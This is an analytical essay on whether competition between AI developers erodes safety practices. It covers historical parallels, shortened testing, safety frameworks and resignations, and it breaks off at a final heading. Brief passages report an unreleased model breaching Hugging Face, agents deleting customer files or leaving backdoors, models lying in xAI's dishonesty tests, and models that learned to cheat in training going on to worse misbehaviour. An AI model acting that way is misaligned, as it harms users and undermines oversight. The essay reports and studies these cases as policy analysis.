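Experimental games played for £2 leave out most of what executives deal with, such as governments, secrets and stolen research. Role-playing exercises include these but lack the controls of an experiment. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they had helped to design. Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two large technology companies. Each team divides its research between capabilities and safety, and can act in secret. If a team deploys the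 most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

No team delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Teams playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but they put most of their research into capabilities and hurried to add the missing safety work near the end.

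Ignorance of the danger does not explain this, because in at least 39 of the 43 games, some of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Players were more willing to hold back earlier in the game. Some paused before anyone reached the most advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that those games often went better.

However, the game discourages waiting at the end. It has a final turn, so a team that delays may lose its only chance to win, whereas a real company could release its system six months later. A bad dice roll hurts nobody, and rolling to decide the fate of the world is more exciting than another round of testing. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they had filled in written reports on only 17 of the 43 sessions. The result shows that people who understand the danger and talk about it can still go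 ahead, but not how often a real company would.

### Races to publish protein structures

Scientists who race to publish are competing for their careers. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how detailed each one is and how well it fits the experimental data. Outsiders can use these scores to compare the quality of thousands of projects without relying on anyone's opinion.

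Hill and Stein examined 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They estimated how important each project would have looked beforehand, using facts such as how many papers had already discussed the protein and which organism it came from. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of estimated importance with projects at the 10th.

The promising projects were about 60% more likely than the others to end up in a race between teams. Researchers finished them about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

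Hill and Stein checked whether the quality gap arose because important proteins are harder to study. Adjusting for each protein's size and complexity reduced the gap by only about a tenth. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have much less to gain from being first. They spent slightly longer on promising projects, and their quality fell much less.

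Comparing the two kinds of team gives a better estimate of the effect of competition. By this estimate, competition made researchers finish promising projects about four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average structure down to the 34th percentile. Hill and Stein consider this estimate conservative, because the structural genomics groups may have felt some competition too.

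They also ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told them, at random, either that a rival team was probably working on it or that nobody else was. Those told of a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. Yet their score on a list of six quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. Perhaps the biologists planned to save most of the time by working harder or putting other projects aside, or didn't like to admit they would skip checks. Surveys of researchers in other sciences gave broadly similar results.

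The lower quality had practical consequences. By a common rule of thumb, about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were not detailed enough for designing drugs. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to do a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

Researchers were more careful when their jobs depended less on coming first. The structural genomics groups, which were under less of this pressure, still deposited their results about a year sooner on average than ordinary laboratories, largely because they often skipped writing a paper. But they also worked on simpler proteins, so their record doesn't prove that ordinary laboratories could do the same.

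The reward for winning these races was fairly small. In an earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish it. According to iSchools, an association of university information schools, the beaten teams were also nearly 20% less likely to get into a top journal. In a survey, 877 structural biologists greatly overestimated both the chance of losing and the harm it would do. If scientists rush for a modest reward that they overrate, AI companies could well rush for a much larger one. Showing the companies that second place is more rewarding than they think might slow them down.

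The comparison is weaker on harm, because a poor protein structure is an inconvenience that another team can correct later, while a dangerous AI system could do its damage before anyone replaced it. That makes rushing riskier, but it also gives a developer more reason to be careful. AI safety also has no equivalent of the archive's quality scores, so a similar decline in AI might go unnoticed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

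The 737 MAX is a better guide to what happens when lives depend on a product. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer for years, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. That summer Boeing dropped the idea and decided to put larger engines on the 737, which first flew in the 1960s.

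The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the new aircraft without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

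Boeing had evidence of the danger in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a wrongful MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The US House transportation committee described this test in its 2020 report on the aircraft and concluded that Boeing had been under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo.

In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and the crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

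Care improved only after regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and limited how far it could push the nose down, and the FAA required simulator training for pilots. The hurried design hurt Boeing in the race more than it helped. The crisis cost the company about $20 billion, and in 2019 it delivered 380 aircraft while Airbus delivered 863.

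The improvement did not extend to everything Boeing made. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts.

Rivalry was one of several causes. Boeing had spent years cutting costs, and the FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. Airbus was in the same rivalry and had no comparable disaster, partly because its jet sat higher off the ground and had room for larger engines. Flying also became much safer over the decades that the two companies competed. The case fits the narrower claim that a company that has fallen behind may cut corners when its regulator relies on it for information. Boeing in 2011 is better evidence for this than the trailing players in Domingos and Han's game, because Boeing had billions of dollars to lose if its product failed.

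AI companies, like Boeing, know far more about their products than regulators do, and they can set aside an alarming internal test just as easily. But the response to Boeing's 737 MAX crashes is harder to repeat with AI. Investigators traced both crashes to the same software within months, and regulators could ground every aircraft of that type. An AI system's failures may be harder to trace to one cause, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

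### The first atomic bomb

American and British scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By mid-1942, German officials had decided they could not produce a bomb in time for the war and had reduced the work to a small research programme. The American laboratory at Los Alamos did not open until 1943. In November 1944, an intelligence team led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit read captured papers in Strasbourg and learned how little Germany had achieved. For more than two years, the Allies had been racing a rival that was no longer trying to build a bomb. American leaders similarly overestimated the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, when they feared a "missile gap".

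The discovery did not slow the project down. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 and is the only scientist known to have resigned because the German threat had gone. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that many of his colleagues stayed to find out whether the bomb would work, and that others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan.

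The continuing war was a real reason to hurry, so the race did not continue purely out of habit. Fear of a rival had brought together money, people and an organisation, which then served other goals.

Time pressure affected some kinds of care more than others. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues took the idea seriously, and Hans Bethe's calculations showed that it was extremely unlikely. The scientists were more careful about this danger, which would have killed them too, than about the danger to people living near the test site in New Mexico. President Truman was about to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, and Oppenheimer later described "incredible pressure" to test the bomb before the meeting began. The test took place the day before, on July 16, 1945, after a night of storms. The army neither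 warned nor evacuated nearby residents, and radioactive fallout landed on their homes and farms.

The end of the race to build the atomic bomb did not make Los Alamos careful. In August 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian dropped a brick onto an experiment with a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two parts of an assembly around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and the radiation killed him too. Los Alamos then stopped doing such experiments by hand and built machines that staff could operate from a quarter of a mile away.

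The clearest parallels for AI are that a developer can misjudge how close its rival is, and that a large project can keep going at full speed after its original reason for hurrying has gone. The parallel is weaker on care, because Los Alamos was a secret wartime laboratory with no customers to lose, and Bethe could use known physics to calculate whether the worst outcome was possible. AI developers have no comparable calculation for loss of control.

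## Have AI companies cut back on safety because of rivals?

AI companies have clearly cut back on safety several times since 2023, but the reasons are harder to establish. A company that shortens a safety test rarely says it did so because of a competitor, and much of the evidence comes from leaks and from employees who left unhappy.

### Time for testing

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, but it tested GPT-4o for little more than a week before releasing it in May 2024. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into a week to keep to its launch date. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, the day before the conference opened.

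OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. According to the Journal, a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's August safety report rated the model's persuasiveness as "medium", which was within the limit.

The dates make this case some of the best evidence that rivalry reduces care. A company without competitors might also rush a launch, but it would have little reason to mind whether it launched on a Monday or a Wednesday.

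By April 2025, short tests seemed to have become normal at OpenAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes a Financial Times report, based on eight people familiar with the matter, that staff and outside groups now had only days to assess new models. They sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and the word "reckless" came from a current tester. The Financial Times's sources blamed competitive pressure.

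OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a growing set of automated tests, meant to keep up with more frequent model improvements. The company promised to keep doing slower, expert-led checks as well.

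Automation can explain part of the change. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and many new models are updates of ones the company has already tested. But one week is about 26 times shorter than six months, and some dangers take people a while to find. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test would have missed them unless the new methods were about nine times as fast.

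Less is known about 2026. METR, an outside group, had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, but that was only part of the testing and doesn't show how long Anthropic's own staff took. OpenAI decided on August 7 that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After further tests, it confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. It spent 25 days on a single danger, so OpenAI does take longer when it has already found something alarming. There have been no comparable leaks about testing times at Google, Meta and xAI, which may mean that they test for longer or only that their staff talk less.

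### Missing and late safety reports

Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, when they release an important model. It describes the tests they ran and what they found. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and 11 other companies promised to be open about how they handle severe risks. Within little more than a year, three of them had released prominent models without a safety report.

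Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 and published its model card on August 20. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities.

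A late report means that the public was using the model before outsiders could check the developer's work, though it doesn't prove that a test was missing. Google's explanation also shows how haste can weaken reporting without anyone deciding to skip it, since a company can call a product experimental and still offer it to the public. None of the three developers mentioned competitors.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, so leaving out a report now carries a legal risk. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI said it had complied, because those safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long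 periods. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Developers publish their "if-then" commitments in policies called safety frameworks. These are the best place to look for competitors' influence, because several mention competitors explicitly.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the April 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, and that OpenAI stopped testing separately for persuasion, in which its recent models had already reached "medium". OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules on use instead. It also added a clause stating that "we may adjust our requirements"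 if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

To use the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger in the world had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote several critics of the clause, including Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute.

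OpenAI's reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a second may add little danger. Loss of control is different because each system can fail on its own. If two systems each have a 10% chance of escaping control, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%. Read strictly, OpenAI's conditions would therefore not allow it to relax its safeguards against misaligned systems, whatever a rival had done. But OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and the framework allows them to reject the safety group's advice.

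OpenAI's next big change went in the other direction. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after the finding about Astra and after another unreleased OpenAI model breached the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The 2025 framework had required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level.

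Anthropic has made the most important retreat on safety. Its September 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

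Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", but that it looks likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between honoring it and staying competitive.

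Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a strong case for safety, it will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic's position is much like that of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whose care depends on the size of its lead. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, which could easily be the usual situation because leads in AI have mostly been short.

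A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress and seems likely to speed it up further. METR found in October that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, which is close to the second threshold. How Anthropic interprets its own definition may soon determine whether it has any binding commitment to wait. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

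Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that the company did not lower any protection it already had. Anthropic also began publishing reports on the overall risk from its models, and outsiders review some of these reports. But it turned some costly future protections, such as security strong enough to resist well-funded attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some no longer trust such commitments by AI companies.

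Some of Anthropic's earlier changes had little to do with competitors, according to the company. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. It reasoned that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and much less from an employee stealing one. That may be right, but the timing makes it look as though Anthropic narrowed the standard to one it could meet by launch day.

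In February 2025, a year before Anthropic dropped its pledge, Google DeepMind published a framework in which it recommended some protections for the whole industry and warned that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it widened the framework to cover harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. The two companies were under similar competitive pressure but moved in opposite directions on much the same danger, which suggests that they honestly disagreed about how serious it was.

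In its February 2025 framework, Meta committed to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. This limit depends on rivals, because a model doesn't uniquely enable an attack if a competitor's model already offers the same help. The new framework Meta published with its model Muse Spark in April 2026 also covers loss of control.

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months. It missed that deadline by more than three months. The finished framework set a limit on dishonesty, under which a model may lie in up to half of the cases in a test designed to tempt it. This is a low standard, but xAI had set no numerical limit of this kind before, so its record shows a late start more than a retreat.

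### Staff, computing power and money

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues asked for one-third of AI research budgets to go to safety. No leading developer regularly publishes a comparable figure, and the few numbers available measure different things.

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023. It announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month and said it was merging the work into its wider research.

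Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety work's share of its computing power would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied only to what the company had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, as the industry's roughly did, that amount would be about 0.7% of its total in 2026. Safety work's share can therefore shrink without anyone cutting it, because everything else grows faster.

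Data on staffing is just as incomplete. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in 2024, estimated that about 30 people at the company had been working on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained by that August. OpenAI then had well over 1,000 employees. His count left out people who work on the safety of current products, so it understates the company's total safety effort.

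OpenAI's most recent estimate, from August 2026, is larger: monitoring its models' behaviour takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. If monitored work made up 40% of OpenAI's computing, for example, the monitoring would add another 8%. OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. The company has committed significant computing power to monitoring while racing its rivals, but this goes to watching existing models rather than to the research that Bengio and colleagues had in mind.

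The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026 and gave the work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said that leaders for each danger now report to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that both accounts agree on the new arrangement. Experts who work alongside the engineers may notice problems sooner, but no single team then sees all the risks. The reported motive was to streamline the company before it sold shares to the public.

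### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and protects whistleblowers. The experts worked from public documents and a questionnaire that only some of the companies answered. The grades follow the American school scale from A to F.

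| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

All five companies improved in a year when competition grew fiercer, which is some evidence against the view that rivalry steadily makes companies less careful. But no company scored above a D in either 2025 edition of the index on existential safety, meaning plans for keeping much more powerful systems under control.

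The index has limits. Its indicators and graders changed between editions, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more without testing more. The July 2025 edition gave OpenAI credit for its published policies three months after the reports that it had shortened its tests. Because the index compares companies with an ideal, it can't show what they would have done without rivals.

The average score on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The 2025 edition used harder questions, which explains part of the fall. Companies that worry about being copied would also be expected to disclose less, whether or not they are careful in private.

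### What people who left have said

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He had seen the team's shortage of computing power himself, but he then joined Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him a stake in how the two companies compared.

The resignation that drew the most attention was Jacob Coxon's, on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also said that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press.

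His former employer hardly disputed this. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". These admissions are more credible because they could drive away Anthropic's customers and investors. But Coxon trained models and did not test them, so his account is good evidence of the hurry and of what his colleagues believed, but weaker evidence of whether anybody dropped a safety measure.

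David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI had always learned by trial and error, and that this method guarantees occasional failures, which become more serious as the systems advance. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slow planning.

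Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed the lack of care on the way OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next". A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

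People who resign in protest are a skewed sample, since those who think their company is careful enough tend to stay and keep quiet. This matters less here because the 1,171 current employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the same pressure, though they did not list specific safety measures that their companies had dropped.

### How much of this was because of rivals?

Competition is only one possible cause of these cuts. Companies may also rush for ordinary commercial reasons, better tools can make a shorter test just as good, and managers may sincerely conclude that a danger is smaller than they had thought.

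| Case | Who blamed competitors | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's short tests, 2024 | People who spoke to reporters | A launch date fixed in advance |
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | People who spoke to reporters | Automation, smaller updates |
| Late or missing reports, 2025 | None of the companies | "Experimental" releases, weak rules |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | OpenAI, in the policy itself | Little added danger from a second system |
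| Anthropic's dropped pledge, 2026 | Anthropic | Lack of regulation, uncertain tests |
| OpenAI's preparedness team, 2026 | Nobody, in published reports | Streamlining before a share sale |

The companies name competitors only when they explain their policies. The claim that rivalry has affected actual tests comes from anonymous employees, and OpenAI gives a different explanation. The record is therefore strong evidence that competition weakens promises about the future, but only moderate evidence that it has already removed safeguards. Weakened promises still matter. Anthropic's pledge to pause was meant for the moment when stopping would be expensive, and the company withdrew it as that moment seemed to get closer.

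Competitors are also a convenient excuse, so Anthropic's explanation would be more convincing if the company delayed once its rivals had agreed to delay too.

Pressure from investors is especially hard to separate from rivalry. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations of over a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell when their leaders called for slower development. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* treats the stock market as a strong incentive of its own, alongside each company's fear that the other would take advantage of a slowdown. But investors pay partly for a company's position relative to its competitors, so some of the market's pressure also comes from rivalry.

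Timing doesn't settle the question either. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's tests got shorter as competition increased, but the company also gained experience, automated its tests and saw GPT-4 do less harm than some had feared. Any of these could also explain the shorter tests. In 2026 competition was at least as intense, yet OpenAI added safeguards and slowed some of its training. A model that reached the Critical level and a serious breach seem to have influenced OpenAI more than competition did. If so, competition may reduce caution most before a danger becomes visible, when a company can still tell itself that nothing has gone wrong.

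### Models that companies held back

Developers have sometimes held back a model despite commercial reasons to release it. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, Constantin reports. OpenAI's revenue was barely growing that autumn, and a new flagship model might have helped. The company has also said that its temporary halts in training that year cost it money and weakened its position against competitors.

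In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but the decision also brought it much publicity, and it didn't have to find enough chips to serve the public.

Delaying a product for safety costs a company less when the product earns little. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years, because it wanted to run more safety tests and could not recall the model once people had downloaded it. The delay lasted less than a month, and OpenAI planned to give the model away.

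Anthropic probably lost much more from an earlier decision. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept it private, partly for further testing and partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained the lead with the public that Anthropic might have had. Anthropic launched Claude on March 14, 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

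## Can competition make developers more careful?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that decisions like holding Claude back will start a "race to the top", in which companies become more careful because their rivals are. The models of racing mostly treat care as a disadvantage, but Amodei argues that it can also help a company attract staff, customers and good press.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes several ways competition could make developers more careful. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can use. Some recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice, "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. The aim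 is to make every company's AI safer than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

Amodei is better placed to know why people joined Anthropic than why its competitors changed. His description of the process also gives no example of a practice that spread this way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but notes that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals could then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice.

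### How large a reward would it take?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, safety costs a team speed. Suppose that a reputation for care earns back a fraction b of that cost by attracting better staff and more customers. The leader's safety level is then

s = D / (e(1 − b)),

up to a maximum of 1, where D is its lead and e is how bad losing is relative to a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, earning back half the cost raises the leader's safety level from 0.3 to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%.

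When two teams are exactly level, however, D is zero and they take no precautions unless doing so earns back its full cost. The result is less extreme when luck plays a part, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of the race. There, earning back half the cost doubles the safety level of two equal competitors, unless they were already more than halfway to complete safety. Both versions require outsiders to be able to see how careful a company is. If they can't, the company has a reason to put its effort into visible precautions.

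### Customers, courts and insurers

Customers notice when an AI agent deletes their files. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about agents and has published 3,607 without verifying them. An AI classifier labelled 622 as destructive actions and only 15 as backdoors, which are secret ways into a system. Backdoors may be rare, but users also can't report the ones they haven't found.

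A customer has much less reason to pay for protection against a global disaster than against harm from its own AI agent. Suppose a precaution lowers a customer's chance of losing $100 million by one percentage point. If the danger comes from the customer's own agent, buying the safer product is worth $1 million to the customer. If the danger is a global disaster, the purchase helps only if it leads the developer to take the precaution. A customer that provides 0.1% of the developer's revenue might make that 0.1 percentage points more likely, which would be worth $1,000 to the customer. Customers therefore have a similar problem to developers, who ignore the part of the danger that falls on others.

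Competition for recruits could reward kinds of care that competition for customers doesn't, if enough of the people companies want to hire fear a catastrophe for moral reasons. Such a person might turn down a better-paid job at a careless company, even though one person's choice barely changes the risk.

Demand for reliable products may still help with larger dangers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Training that stops everyday cheating might therefore prevent some of the worse behaviour too. But customers couldn't tell an honest model from one that hid its cheating well, so they would have no reason to prefer the honest one.

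Liability can make a developer pay for harm to people who never bought its product. In Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, Bengio said governments could use liability and transparency to make competing developers more careful. Amodei also wants companies to pay when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care, but he thinks liability is not enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, partly because a company may not be able to pay for all the harm it causes.

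Some penalties could discourage strong safety promises, because a company that promises less has less to violate. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework. The maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its reported run rate in July 2026.

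Insurers could encourage care by charging safer developers less, or by refusing to cover a company that doesn't allow outside testing. To set a price, they need to estimate how often things go wrong. They could learn how often AI systems delete files or leak data, but there is no claims history for loss of control, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

### Safety frameworks as a test

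If companies copy each other's good practices, it should show in their safety frameworks, which are public and dated. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only these three of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments that month had already published one. The March 2025 edition lists twelve companies with frameworks.

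The first two followers fit Amodei's account well, since no law required them to publish anything. The other nine frameworks came after the Seoul summit, where companies promised governments they would write them. That promise explains the timing at least as well as competition for staff does. Four more companies later joined the 16 original signatories, but in late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had not signed.

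The early frameworks may have had more influence through the law, now that California and the EU's code of practice ask for such documents. Legal rules apply even to companies that don't care what recruits think of them. A careful developer can make such laws easier to pass by showing that their requirements are practical, but the pressure on its rivals then comes from the government rather than the market.

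The demanding parts of the frameworks spread less widely than the easy ones. In METR's December 2025 edition, all twelve frameworks included safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and seven included tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. The counts cover only whether a subject appears in a framework and don't measure how strong the commitment is.

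Stelling and colleagues, at the research group SaferAI, assessed the strength of the twelve frameworks by scoring them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Even Anthropic scored 20 points below that, so it had not adopted all of its rivals' best practices.

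Cost does not explain the whole gap. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and eight of the twelve companies scored zero on that criterion. Appointing such an executive costs little compared with delaying a model. Some of the eight may have one without mentioning it, since Stelling and colleagues graded documents, not behaviour. Their scores also involve judgement, and because they cover a single moment, they can't show whether the gap is closing.

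Copying can also lower standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let them weaken their protections together. By the end of 2025, companies had copied the idea of a safety framework much more than the strictest parts of existing frameworks.

### Does a public ranking change behaviour?

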